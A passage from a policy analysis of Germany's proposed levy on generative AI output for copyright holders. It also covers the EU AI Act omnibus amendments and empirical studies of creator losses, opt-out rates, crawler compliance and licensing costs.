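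Hubig's main argument for a fee on output is that EU law applies when an AI system generates content in the EU, wherever the developer trained the model. She noted that the Munich court had applied American law to Suno's training in the United States, and argued that a rule covering only training would not go far enough. The fee would also spare authors from having to find traces of their works in a chatbot's answers.

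There is also an economic reason to charge for output, because developers do most of their copying before they sell anything and earn money when people use the finished system. De la Durantaye (2026), in *Stellungnahme für das öffentliche Fachgespräch des Ausschusses für Kultur und Medien*, told the German parliament that rights holders fear developers will use their works to build applications that replace them. A fee on competing output responds to that fear more directly than a fee on copying.

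German collecting societies had proposed something similar. In November 2025, Robert Staats of VG Wort suggested a right to payment for output, stressing that this was a personal opinion. GEMA told the parliament's culture committee in February 2026 that any payment model must include output. Its 2024 entry in the parliament's lobby register, *Generative Künstliche Intelligenz*, had called for a stronger licensing market. The Deutscher Kulturrat, the umbrella organisation of German cultural associations, wants licences first. It also wants the government to examine a flat-rate claim, mainly for output that no longer resembles the works behind it.

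Cornelißen found no proof that the government took its idea from the societies, but noted that they would benefit. They would manage a potentially large new source of income and deduct their costs from it.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A chatbot provider earns €1 billion a year in the EU and pays a 2% levy, or €20 million. A collecting society for texts keeps 10% for its costs and distributes the remaining €18 million. The rights holders who have left their works open to training have written 90 billion words between them. They earn €9 billion a year from those works from ordinary sources such as book sales and subscriptions.

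The society could divide the money by length, paying €200 per million words, or by ordinary income, paying €2 for every €1,000 earned.

| Rights holder | Words open to training | Ordinary income a year | Share by length | Share by income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist | 1 million | €30,000 | €200 | €60 |
| Newspaper | 300 million | €15 million | €60,000 | €30,000 |
| Songwriter, for lyrics | 60,000 | €100,000 | €12 | €200 |

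The choice of distribution key affects the songwriter more than any plausible change in the levy rate would, because a hit song has few words and earns a lot. The novelist and the newspaper would prefer the first key.

None of the three would receive much. Even at 7%, the top of Voss's suggested range for a fee on global turnover, the novelist would receive at most €700. The newspaper's €60,000 is 0.4% of its ordinary income. Real payments could be higher, because many providers would pay and some have much larger revenues, but the money could also be divided among more works.

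### Who pays, and for which output

tagesschau's *Bundesregierung will KI-Anbieter zur Kasse bitten* (2026) describes the test as whether the content competes with works that people have created. For a music generator such as Suno, this is fairly easy to apply, because nearly everything it sells is music. Cornelißen expects advertising copy and generated pictures to count as well, but finds it completely unclear whether computer code or a list of software tests would.

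Suppose only 40% of the hypothetical provider's revenue comes from competing output. If the levy applies only to that part, it falls to €8 million, and the most the novelist could receive falls from €200 to €80. Somebody would have to determine that share, and the same monthly subscription may cover a short story, a tax question and a wedding speech. A provider that classified its own answers would have an incentive to count few of them as competing.

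Makers of copying devices have had a similar argument. In *Padawan*, a 2010 case about a Spanish seller of blank discs, the EU Court of Justice held that member states may not charge the private-copying levy on equipment clearly reserved for other uses. That ruling interpreted the 2001 copyright directive, so it would not directly govern a new fee, but a company that used AI only to write software tests would make the same complaint.

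Revenue is also an awkward base for the levy. A free chatbot may earn very little, and the price of an email program may include a writing assistant. Lawmakers could charge for each piece of output instead, but they would then need to decide how much to charge for a limerick compared with a film script.

The proposal would charge providers of generative AI services, so even a small firm that builds a chatbot on someone else's model would probably have to pay. The firm might try to recover the money from the model's developer through their contract. If someone downloads a model and runs it on a home computer, there is no service provider to charge.

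According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Urheberrecht*, a justice ministry spokesperson did not explain how Germany would make Chinese providers pay, and referred instead to forthcoming consultations at EU level. The EU has some experience of collecting money from foreign internet companies, since it charges VAT on digital services where the consumer lives, even if the seller is elsewhere. This works better with large companies that want to stay on the market than with small foreign websites that have no office or bank account in Europe.

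### How to measure a work's share

Ideally, a collecting society would pay each author according to how much her work had contributed to the model's output. In principle, a developer could measure this by training the model again without her work and comparing the results. Nobody could afford to do this for millions of works, and the difference would usually be too small to notice. The society would therefore need a substitute measure, such as length or income.

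VG Wort already counts visits to texts on the internet with an invisible pixel, and pays authors whose texts reach a minimum length and a minimum number of visits in a year. This method could suit news articles, which people read online, better than novels. But popularity with human readers is only a rough guide to a text's value for training AI. A repair manual with few readers may teach a model something it could not learn from many popular articles about the same football match.

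Another weakness of payment by length is that someone could publish millions of machine-written words and claim a share for them. EU copyright protects only human creations, so the claim should fail, but the society would often be unable to tell that a machine wrote the words.

The money also has to be divided between authors and companies. The newspaper in the example gets €60,000, and its journalists would expect some of it. In *Reprobel*, a 2015 case about Belgian payments for photocopying, the EU Court of Justice objected to giving publishers part of the authors' compensation without requiring the publishers to let authors benefit from it. The 2019 copyright directive then allowed member states to give publishers a share.

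A similar problem arises in film because German law presumes that people who work creatively on a film grant the producer the rights to exploit it, so a payment to the producer may never reach the editor. In a joint statement with other film associations, the film editors' association BFS calls for a direct claim to payment alongside any licences (BFS, 2026).

### What happens when authors leave

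If rights holders who own half the words in the example opted out and the levy stayed at €20 million, the rest would receive twice as much. The novelist's share by length would rise to €400. The provider would pay the same levy for half the material, plus the price of any licences it bought from those who opted out.

Providers would surely ask to deduct the cost of such licences from their payments to the fund. That seems fair, but the fund could then shrink whenever a large publisher signed a contract, even if small authors' works were still just as useful. If lawmakers refused the deduction, providers would have less money and less reason to buy licences. The press reports contain no rule on this, although it would strongly affect how licensing and the fund work together.

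### Foreign authors

If the 90 billion words all belong to EU authors, and foreign authors with another 180 billion words are paid from the same money, the novelist's share by length falls from €200 to about €67. The difference could well be this large in practice, because models are trained on a great deal of English text by American and British authors.

The Berne Convention generally requires a country to give foreign authors the same rights in their works as it gives its own authors. A government that wanted to keep the money in Europe could argue that the fee is not based on a right in a work, because the AI output need not contain a work. This argument is risky for the fee's supporters, who want to present the fee as copyright and not as a tax on AI.

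In *RAAP*, a 2020 case about fees for playing recorded music in public, the EU Court of Justice ruled that Ireland could not deny performers from outside the European Economic Area their share, because EU law contained no such limit. So EU lawmakers would at least have to write any exclusion of foreigners into the law themselves. If they included everyone, European authors would still receive nothing comparable from countries without such a fee.

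### Comparison with other ways of paying

A levy on training would charge developers for copying works to build a model. A statutory licence allows a use without the author's consent in return for payment, as with private copying. In an ordinary licensing deal, the parties themselves decide what the developer may do and how much it pays. Some of these can overlap; for example, a levy on training could be the payment for a statutory licence.

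| Model | What the provider pays for | Can the novelist refuse training? | Would she be paid if the provider trained in Iowa? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German proposal | Competing output in the EU | Yes, but she loses her share of the fee | Yes, if her works are open to training |
| Levy on training | Copies made for training | Depends on the law | Probably not |
| Statutory licence | Uses that the law permits | No | Only if it also covers a use in the EU |
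| Licensing deal | Whatever the contract covers | Yes | Yes, if she has a contract |

A levy on training has a clearer link to copyright, because training involves copying. But it is easier to avoid by training abroad, and start-ups would have to pay it before they know whether anyone will buy their products. It might also raise little money. If the invented provider spent €200 million on training, the levy rate would have to be 10% to raise the same €20 million. A fee on output continues for as long as people use the model, so authors would share in its success.

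A statutory licence would give developers the most certainty, because nobody could withdraw works from their datasets and no one would need to check opt-outs. Authors who want control would like it least for the same reason. The existing German system is not a settled model, since the justice ministry commissioned a study on reforming payments for uses that the law permits. The Kulturrat responded to the study in its *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Kulturrates zur Studie des BMJV* (2026).

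Licensing deals can be made without setting a levy rate or defining competing output. They work well for a record company whose catalogue developers of music generators want, but not for a novelist whose million words a developer can do without. The German proposal would keep licensing deals for rightsholders like the record company and add a standard payment for those like the novelist, which is sensible as long as the payment is worth the trouble of claiming it.

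Switzerland, which is outside the EU, is working on a different combination that includes payment, a duty to obtain a licence and a reversed burden of proof, according to the title of Martin Steiger's account of a talk in Bern (2026) by an official of the Swiss intellectual property institute.

### News media

The government treats media companies separately because they lose visitors and income when chatbots summarise their articles. Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Kommt ein EU-Vergütungsmodell?* reports that media companies are to get better protection. Cornelißen reports in more detail that the government asks for an examination of whether EU copyright law has gaps here and whether publishers can enforce their press publishers' right. Parliament went much further by demanding express consent for retrieval.

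The output fee might help newspapers a little. A short summary in new words competes with an article because many people will read only one of the two. But under the reported model, payment depends only on consent to training, so a newspaper that opted out of training would get no share of the fee, even if a chatbot fetched its articles every day.

The newspaper in the example would therefore have to compare €60,000 with what it could earn from a licence. If a provider offered €500,000 for both the archive and the daily news, it would clearly choose the licence. A local paper with no offer would probably take the fee, but it would probably still lose its readers.

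### Proof of compliance

Germany also wants anyone who offers a model in the EU to prove compliance with EU copyright law, wherever the training took place. The AI Act already requires providers to have a copyright policy, but having to prove compliance would be a stricter requirement. Germany would also make it easier for rights holders to opt out and to check whether developers have respected their choice.

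It is unclear what would count as proof, who would examine it and what would happen to a provider that failed. A complete record of websites and opt-outs might be enough for a new model, but for an older one the records may no longer exist.

Schwarzkopp doubts that the demand can achieve much in music, because tools such as Suno are already widespread. It could still affect the next generation of models. But if authorities enforced it strictly, providers might keep some models out of Europe. The government warns that new rules could raise the price of the large models that other companies build on, or make them less available.

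### Objections to paying on output

Copyright does not protect authors from competition as such, so a fee on competing output needs another justification. If the fee does compensate authors for competition, excluding those who have opted out is odd, since a chatbot's stories compete with their novels just as much.

Supporters can reply that the fee pays for training and is charged on output only because that is a convenient way to collect it. The levy on copying devices works similarly, since buyers pay it without anyone checking which songs or articles they later copy. The comparison explains why only authors who leave their works open to training should be paid. It fits less well with Hubig's point about jurisdiction, because the private copying behind the German levy takes place in Germany, while a chatbot may have been trained elsewhere.

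EU lawmakers could avoid this difficulty by creating a new right, as they did in 1996 for the makers of databases and in 2019 for press publishers. They would then have to justify it as a new charge on AI rather than as enforcement of existing copyright.

Another objection is that a pure output fee would also apply to a company that trains its model only on licensed works and works whose copyright has expired. The model's stories would still compete with the novelist's, so the company would be charged as much as a rival that trained on her books for free. It would pay for its training material twice, first through licences and then through the fee. Lawmakers could exempt companies that prove they used no works covered by the collective route, and the proposed duty of proof could provide the evidence. Without an exemption, the fee would reduce the incentive to license anything.

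Authors worry instead that opting out would leave them in a weak negotiating position. *Leitplanken für generative KI* (2026), from the Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance of German authors' organisations, calls for an opt-in system. Under the German model, a provider pays nothing extra to add another book to a dataset unless the author has opted out, in which case it needs a licence. Developers would therefore prefer books whose authors have not opted out. The reply is that most authors cannot negotiate today either, and that some payment is better than none. This is convincing for authors who mainly want money, but much less so for those who want to decide whether their work is used.

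The internet industry association eco rejects the premise that the law needs to change. Its *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog der Bund-Länder-Arbeitsgruppe „KI und Urheberrecht“* (2026) describes existing EU copyright law as a balanced basis for enforcing and exploiting rights in generative AI. But that law does not provide payment for a novelist whose books helped to train a model that never repeats them, and the two sides disagree about whether she should be paid.

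A more practical objection is cost. Cornelißen expects providers to pass the fee on to customers. At 2%, a €20 monthly subscription would rise by about 40 cents, which few people would notice, but the novelist in the example would receive at most €200 a year. A rate high enough to replace a significant part of an author's income would noticeably raise costs for customers and for small European firms that build on other companies' models.

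The money could also take a long time to arrive. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice was still deciding whether authors could claim levies on printers and computers sold before 2008, even though those machines were easy to count.

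## Germany's wish for a lighter AI Act

The German government, which proposed this fee, had spent much of the previous year asking the EU to loosen its AI rules. In April 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised to try to free industrial AI from the AI Act's "too narrow corset" (heise online, *Hannover Messe*). Seven months later Weimer, whose office reports directly to Merz, led the call for stronger copyright.

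### What Germany asked for

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Their makers must assess risks, keep detailed documentation and make sure a person can oversee the system. One group, in Annex III, covers sensitive uses such as recruitment and biometric surveillance. The other, based on Annex I, covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as toys and machinery. The duties were due to apply to the first group from August 2026 and to the second from August 2027.

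Germany wanted to delay both by a year. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger was the first to propose this. According to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*, the delay became the most important item on a long German list of changes to the Act after weeks of intensive talks within the government. The practical reason for the request was that the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were late.

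France backed the delay at a Franco-German summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025 (Brandstätter 2025, *12-month delay for EU AI Act's high-risk regime*). Sweden and Czechia had argued for a delay for months, according to CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*. Wildberger told the summit that regulation was too complicated and that AI could become Europe's "digital comeback" (heise online's *European Digital Summit*).

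The next day, the Commission presented its proposal, a package of amendments to several digital laws called the "digital omnibus". The package was also meant to reduce paperwork for small and medium-sized firms. Euronews (2025) reports that Germany and France supported this aim. The Commission proposed extending some of the AI Act's easier terms for such firms, including simpler documentation, to companies with up to 750 employees.

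Merz then asked for more than a delay. At an industry summit in Antwerp in early 2026, he called for far-reaching cuts in regulation across the whole economy, according to the Federal Chancellery's *The time to act is now* (2026). On 19 April, at the Hanover industrial fair, he said he would try to exempt industrial AI from the current rules where possible. GMA News' *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation* reports that he thought industrial AI needed more freedom than consumer AI.

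### What it obtained

Other governments resisted Merz's exemption. Four days after his speech, Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI and were heading for open conflict with Parliament. Talks between the Council and Parliament broke down over the issue at the end of April. On 7 May they reached a provisional deal, which Köver (2026) describes in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*. The amendments took effect on 27 July.

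| What Germany wanted | Original rule | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| One more year for sensitive uses (Annex III) | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later |
| One more year for AI in regulated products (Annex I) | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028, twelve months later |
| An exemption for industrial AI | The AI Act applies alongside product law | Machinery leaves the Act's direct scope; for other products, the Act gives way where sector rules contain comparable AI requirements |

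Germany therefore got at least the delay it had asked for, and part of the exemption. The Council had rejected the exemption in April, so Merz probably owed that part more to Parliament than to his fellow heads of government.

The machinery rule matters most to German industry. Suppose a company builds a forklift truck whose AI detects people and triggers the emergency brake. Under the original AI Act, the company would have had to satisfy both the machinery law and the Act's high-risk rules. Now only the machinery law will apply directly. The Commission is to add AI safety requirements to that law through delegated acts, which it can adopt without a full legislative procedure. Hannover Messe's *EU Relaxes Key AI Requirements for the Mechanical Engineering Industry* (2026) presents this as a way to avoid double regulation.

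The forklift example comes from Ståhl and Romani (2026), two trade unionists who oppose the change. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, they point out that the Commission has until August 2028 to transfer the safeguards. Manufacturers can follow technical standards in the meantime, but those cannot give workers protection that the law does not guarantee. The European consumer organisation BEUC also criticised the machinery rule, and warned that another clause would let the Commission remove more AI systems from the Act later. Industry, however, complained that the wider deregulation was too slow, according to *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026).

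The omnibus also banned "nudifier" apps, which create sexualised images of identifiable people without their consent. It thus relaxed duties for machine builders while tightening rules for some consumer AI, roughly the distinction Merz had drawn in Hanover.

Germany did not try to have the Act repealed. In June 2026 the government's bill to implement it was on the German parliament's agenda (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*).

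### Who speaks for what

The German chancellor sets the general direction of policy, but ministers run their own departments within it. Several ministers deal with AI, and each hears mainly from different people.

Wildberger's digital ministry leads on the AI Act, while Katherina Reiche, the economics minister, speaks for industry. In August 2026 she said that Germany must not squander the opportunity of industrial AI, according to *Reiche sieht Potenzial für KI in der deutschen Industrie*. In early November she called the combination of industry and AI a "mega" opportunity, according to Euronews' *Wirtschaftsministerin* (2026). Merz, Wildberger and Reiche all belong to the centre-right CDU.

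Hubig, the justice minister, belongs to the Social Democrats, the CDU's coalition partner. Weimer belongs to no party. He can represent Germany when culture ministers meet, but Hubig's ministry would take the lead if the Commission proposed a copyright bill.

This division largely explains how the two demands arose. The omnibus went through the digital ministry and the ministers for industry and telecommunications, while the copyright call went through Weimer and the culture ministers, so nobody had to defend both in the same meeting. The two demands also reached the public within days of each other. At the government's digital summit in early November, Merz spoke of an "epochal" shift in power and resources that called for a values-based response, but Leisegang (2026), in *Im Takt der Wirtschaft*, complains that the summit then dealt mainly with growth and the use of data. Hubig outlined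 the fee on AI output about a week later.

Weimer's other plans for large technology companies have not gone smoothly. In 2025 he suggested a 10% levy on platforms such as Google and Meta, and Reiche responded that governments should be talking about fewer trade barriers, not more. The cabinet did adopt his bill on streaming services in May 2026. It would require the larger services, probably eleven companies, to invest 8% of their annual net revenue in European films and series.

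In September the Commission objected that the bill seemed designed more to strengthen Germany as a production location than to protect cultural diversity (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Kommission legt Weimer Steine in den Weg*). It also wanted better market data to justify the amount each company would have to invest. France already requires at least 20%, so the Commission does not object to investment duties in principle. But Weimer's office, or Hubig's, would have to justify the rate of an AI fee at least as carefully.

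### Did the whole government agree to the payment proposal?

The proposal probably had the formal backing of the whole German government. It went to Brussels as the government's reply to the consultation, and German ministries are supposed to settle their differences before they send a position in the government's name. A justice ministry spokesperson then defended it in public, calling authors' share in the value created by AI an "important concern", according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Berlin will KI-Anbieter für Verwertung zahlen lassen*.

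It is less clear how much the economics and digital ministries support it. Neither Wildberger nor Reiche is known to have promoted the fee. The reply's warning about the price and availability of AI models sounds more like something an economics ministry would write than a culture commissioner, and including it may have been a condition of agreement. But the justice ministry could equally have written it, since anyone proposing a new charge has to consider its cost.

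Agreeing to a reply is also easier than voting for a law. When German ministries cannot agree on a bill, Germany often abstains in the Council, which counts against the bill. Germany nearly abstained on the AI Act in early 2024, when Volker Wissing, then digital minister, withheld his support until a few days before the member states approved the final text. If Reiche or Wildberger objected to the details of a copyright bill, Germany could end up helping to defeat it despite having led the call for new law.

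### The case that the positions conflict

The fee and the proposed duty to prove compliance with EU copyright law would both make it more expensive to offer a model in Europe. The internet industry association eco wants copyright rules to protect the competitiveness of European companies and let rights holders share in AI's value through market partnerships. It sees no direct causal link between training and output that would justify individual claims to payment, as long as models do not memorise works. Whether or not eco is right, Merz, who called in Antwerp for far-reaching cuts in regulation for the whole economy, would find it hard to explain why AI providers need a new fee and a new burden of proof.

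German developers would be among those who pay the fee. Black Forest Labs in Freiburg makes image generators, whose pictures compete with those of illustrators and photographers. DeepL in Cologne sells machine translation, which competes with human translators. The German government has a financial interest too. Unternehmen-Heute also reported in November that the government was considering a larger stake in the AI provider Cohere, which would owe the fee.

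A fee on output would apply equally to these companies and their American rivals in Europe, but it could burden the Europeans more overall. If the fee were 2% of EU revenue, a European developer that earned 80% of its revenue in the EU would pay 1.6% of its total revenue, while an American one that earned 20% there would pay 0.4%. The American company could also spread the cost over a much larger business.

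The conflict is clearer for small firms. Germany supported the omnibus partly to reduce their burdens, yet the fee would probably apply to start-ups that build chatbots on other companies' models. A start-up using a free Chinese model would have no contract through which to pass the cost back to the developer. Lawmakers could exempt companies below a certain revenue, but the press reports on the German proposal mention no such exemption.

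### The case that they fit

The relief and the payments mostly concern different companies. The omnibus helped businesses that build AI into machines or use it for sensitive tasks. It did not relax the copyright duties of general-purpose model providers, and Germany is not known to have asked for that. A manufacturer whose AI checks welds for cracks, for example, gains from the machinery rule but would presumably owe no fee, because the AI's output does not compete with creative works such as novels.

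Even if such a manufacturer uses a chatbot, for example to draft manuals, a 2% levy would barely change the subscription price. Complying with the high-risk rules for a single machine can take months of testing and documentation, so the omnibus probably saves many industrial companies more than the levy would cost them.

It is also plausible that American companies would pay most of the money. The music generators that Schwarzkopp names as likely payers, Suno, Udio and Google's Lyria, are all American, and so are the companies behind the best-known chatbots. But the government has published no estimate of who would pay how much, and European services built on these models would pay some of the money.

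This second reading implies a trade risk. The more the fee falls on American companies, the more it will look to Washington like a digital tax, and President Trump has threatened tariffs on countries that impose one. German machine builders, who gained most from the omnibus, export a great deal to the United States, so tariffs could hurt them even though the fee was not meant to affect them. The government therefore has good reason to justify the fee by what authors contribute, regardless of which countries' companies it expects to pay.

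Some legal scholars argue that there is no conflict, because AI depends on human authors. Drexl (2025), of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, writes that anyone who wants to promote AI must promote human creativity. *Wege zur KI Grundvergutung*, a German article in favour of a basic payment for authors, adds that models need new human works to keep up with events and new forms of expression. Otherwise their output becomes flatter as they recombine the same material.

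The argument is strongest for journalism, because a model has no information about last night's town council meeting unless someone reports it. It is weaker for other text, since OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on material from its earlier models. It also assumes that the payments would be large enough to keep people writing, which a few hundred euros a year would not be. Still, it gives a reason to make payment compulsory, because every developer benefits if authors keep working but would prefer that its competitors pay them.

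On balance, the relief Germany obtained for machinery and high-risk systems is compatible with paying authors. The more serious conflict is over access to models, because German manufacturers increasingly build on American and Chinese models, and a strict duty of proof could delay those models in Europe or keep them out. A machine builder could absorb a slightly higher subscription price much more easily than the loss of a model its product depends on.

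## Evidence on losses to creators and costs to AI developers

Supporters of making AI companies pay assume that generative AI takes work and readers away from the people whose material it was trained on. Opponents assume that payment would cost enough to hold back AI in Europe. Researchers have tested parts of the first assumption fairly well but have hardly tested the second.

### Freelance writing and illustration

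Online freelance marketplaces offer some of the best data because they record the jobs clients advertise and often what freelancers earn. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) summarises a study by Demirci and colleagues (2025) that compared job adverts on one large marketplace before and after ChatGPT's release. Within eight months, adverts for writing and coding work that AI could easily do had fallen by 21% relative to adverts for more manual work. Adverts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived.

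The comparison largely rules out a general slump in freelancing as the cause, because a slump would have affected both groups. Causes that affected only some kinds of work, such as the technology industry's cutbacks that winter, remain possible.

Freelancers' earnings fell much less than job adverts. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), freelancers in the writing services most exposed to AI got 2% fewer jobs per month and earned 5% less after ChatGPT's release. Highly rated freelancers also lost work, according to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025).

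Among other freelancers, web developers earned more on average after ChatGPT's release. On the marketplace Upwork, adverts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as adverts overall over two years, while those for video and animation grew by about a third relative to the rest (*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026)).

These results probably overstate the effect on an established novelist or a newspaper's staff, because freelance marketplaces specialise in short, standardised jobs. A copyright fee could also miss some of the people whose losses researchers have measured best. A freelancer who writes product descriptions, for example, often transfers the rights to the client, and the text may be too ordinary to qualify for copyright anyway.

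### Stock photographs

Goldberg and Lam studied a stock-image marketplace that began to accept AI-generated images. Sales of other images then fell by 28%, according to *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026). *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), an analysis for the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, adds that the number of images made without AI fell by about 20%. Buyers benefited from more variety and higher quality.

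That study measured competition from AI output, but Peukert also reviews two studies of platforms whose pictures were used for AI training. Uploads to the photo platform Unsplash fell by roughly 20% after it released images for commercial AI use, and the new pictures were less varied. On another platform that used its contributors' material for training, production fell by 21%, while it stayed stable on a comparable platform.

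This is the closest evidence that training itself changes what creators do. It lends some support to the European Parliament's warning that creators may withdraw and that human creative production may decline. But the studies measured contributions, not income. Unsplash is best known for free pictures, so its photographers may have left because they were angry rather than because they expected to earn less. Peukert, who co-wrote the Unsplash study, acknowledges that none of this research can establish the reason.

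### Forecasts for music

The best-known figures for music are forecasts. In 2024 the consultancy Goldmedia estimated for GEMA and its French counterpart SACEM that AI would put 27% of music creators' income at risk by 2028. Later that year PMP Strategy put the figure at 24% in a worldwide study for CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies.

The organisations that commissioned both studies would manage much of the money from a payment duty. The forecasts could still be right, but they depend on guesses about how many listeners, broadcasters and advertisers will replace human music with generated music. Income "at risk" may also not be lost. Both figures are forecasts and should not be treated as measurements like the freelance results.

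### Visits to news sites

AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries that Google places above many search results. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested their effect on 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Participants installed a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026, and the researchers randomly chose who would see Google as usual and who would see it without the summaries, with the other results moved up to fill the gap. A third group had to use Google's chatbot-like AI Mode, but so many people dropped out that the researchers treat its results as exploratory.

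On searches that triggered a summary, the summary reduced clicks on ordinary results from 0.61 to 0.38 per search, or by 38%. Agarwal and Sen later revised that figure to 39.8%. People did not search more often to make up for it. Those who did click spent no longer on the sites they visited, although Google has argued that its summaries send websites better visitors. The Indian School of Business, where Agarwal works, helped fund the experiment.

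Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the summaries cause the loss of clicks, and Liu cites a second randomised experiment with a similar result. But summaries appeared on only 42% of searches. If people would otherwise have clicked equally often on these and other searches, the loss across all searches would be about 16%. The experiment also covered websites in general, not news sites specifically, and did not measure the websites' income.

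Peukert reports a more reassuring early result from comparing news traffic in the US, where Google had introduced the summaries, with traffic in the EU, where it had not. Overall traffic to news sites stayed stable. *Does AI Displace or Complement Web Traffic?*, by Duch-Brown, Peukert and two colleagues, offers a possible explanation. Summaries can make each person less likely to click but increase total visits if they expose more people to a site's content. Two of the paper's four authors work for the European Commission.

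I would give the experiments more weight for now. Summaries were much rarer at first, and according to figures Liu cites, the share of American searches that showed them rose from 15% to 43% in the year to mid-2026. Agarwal and Sen also found no increase in searching over two weeks that could make up for the lost clicks.

Chatbots may have a different effect. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) used American browsing data from 2019 to 2024 and found that people visited a larger number of different websites after they started using chatbots. This does not mean that they read more news, and the increase may have occurred because people started using chatbots when they had more to look up.

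Publishers' own figures are harder to interpret, because news sites were losing visitors before AI summaries existed. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) finds that until May 2024 the decline was mainly in direct visits, while visits from search engines remained broadly stable. Both then fell, but besides introducing the summaries, Google changed its ranking algorithm that August. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. That period began seven months before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't account for all of the loss.

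Campaigners use much larger numbers. Foxglove's *REVEALED* (2025) presents an estimate, commissioned for the group's legal challenge to Google, that news publishers "could" lose 79% of their search traffic. A publishers' trade body found a median fall of 10% in visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025 (*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026). The 10% figure also comes from an interested party, but it describes what the trade body's members had experienced.

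### Who opts out

Few websites opt out of AI training, and many of those that do may not know it. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026), a study done without outside funding, examined 3.4 million sites in five countries in October 2026. It found that 0.70% of German sites had opted out, compared with 3.82% of Czech ones. In Czechia, 78% of the opt-outs came from default settings, mostly on the online-shop platform Shoptet, which had introduced its default weeks earlier.

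The true opt-out rates are probably higher. Lawenda took the addresses from Common Crawl, which misses many sites that block its crawler. In a random sample of registered Slovak addresses, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% of those on the Common Crawl list. Popular sites also opt out far more often. Of the 131 German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular, 31% opted out.

Copyright owners may object to AI training even if few of them block crawlers. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, surveyed 203 professional artists and found strong demand for ways to block crawlers, but many artists lacked the technical knowledge or control over their websites to use them.

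Germany's payment proposal would make this more important, because rights holders who opted out would lose their share of the fee. A photographer who sells prints through an online-shop platform could lose her share because of a setting she has never seen. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring that rights holders deliberately choose to give up a payment before they lose it.

Website owners also rarely refuse AI when refusing could lose them readers. Since 31 August 2026, Google has let any site leave AI Overviews without losing its place in the ordinary results. Liu checked American results pages for sites that had left, comparing about 22,000 sites that block AI crawlers with 180,000 that do not. A week after the change, Google was still citing more than 99.5% of the 14,871 blocking sites with a full citation record. By mid-November there was no sign of more sites leaving.

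Some publishers may still be deciding after only eleven weeks. But when one publisher refuses, Google can cite a competitor, which is the weakness Schrepel saw in publishers' bargaining position. A right to refuse may therefore do little for a newspaper's income unless many newspapers use it together or the law also provides for payment.

### Whether crawlers obey

Audits show that AI companies differ widely in whether their crawlers obey robots.txt. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) monitored 36 websites under their control for 40 days and changed the instructions in the file. OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot obeyed a complete ban, but the crawlers of ByteDance, Apple and Perplexity mostly did not. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites an earlier test in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl all complied.

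These results contradict the claim by Hornschuh, speaking for German authors' associations, that nobody complies. They support a narrower complaint about particular companies, although crawlers tested in 2025 may behave differently now.

A newspaper can block OpenAI's training crawler and still have ChatGPT fetch its articles for users. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply to these visits because users start them, and Perplexity takes the same view, according to PPC Land. Anthropic says all its bots obey robots.txt.

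Audits of crawlers cannot show which data a company used for training. A company that obeys robots.txt today may still train on older datasets or crawl sites under another name. Parliament's finding of "widespread violation" is therefore plausible but unproven, at least for opt-outs.

### What licences cost

By September 2025, AI developers had signed deals worth at least $300 million with news publishers, scientific publishers and book authors, according to Peukert. The total is probably higher, because companies keep many contracts secret.

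Prices for individual works are rarer. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 per book for a three-year AI licence and kept the same amount for itself. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle an American lawsuit. The payment was compensation for downloading pirated books, so it is a poor guide to the price of a licence.

Both amounts are far more than the €200 a year that the novelist received in the invented example of Germany's fee. But HarperCollins chose which books to offer, and a developer that needs billions of texts would not pay $5,000 for each. Multiplying that price by the size of a dataset therefore would not show how much authors have lost.

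Finding copyright owners is also expensive. Peukert cites research in which clearing the rights to old works cost 20 to 50 times as much as digitising them. About 13% of the EU's in-copyright books are orphan works, whose owners nobody can identify or find. The number of songwriters and publishers per song has tripled in 60 years. These costs support the case for a collective scheme.

Language models answer questions about a copyrighted book less well if developers leave it out of the training data, according to a study by Jia and Nagaraj that Peukert cites.

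### What a payment duty would cost

Peukert's analysis for Parliament contains the most detailed estimate of a general payment duty. Its economic model assumes that AI needs a large stock of existing works and a steady supply of new ones. In the model, if creators get nothing, they produce less, and AI gradually becomes less useful. The model adds up the yearly benefits to users, AI companies and creators, and subtracts the costs of administration and of producing the additional works.

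| Rule | Total benefit a year | Creators' net income from royalties |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory licence with the best fee for society | $98.8 billion | $3 million |
| Voluntary licences with equal bargaining power | $84.6 billion | $32.2 billion |
| Exception without payment or opt-out | $79.8 billion | None |
| Exception with an opt-out, as in current EU law | $73.9 billion | None |

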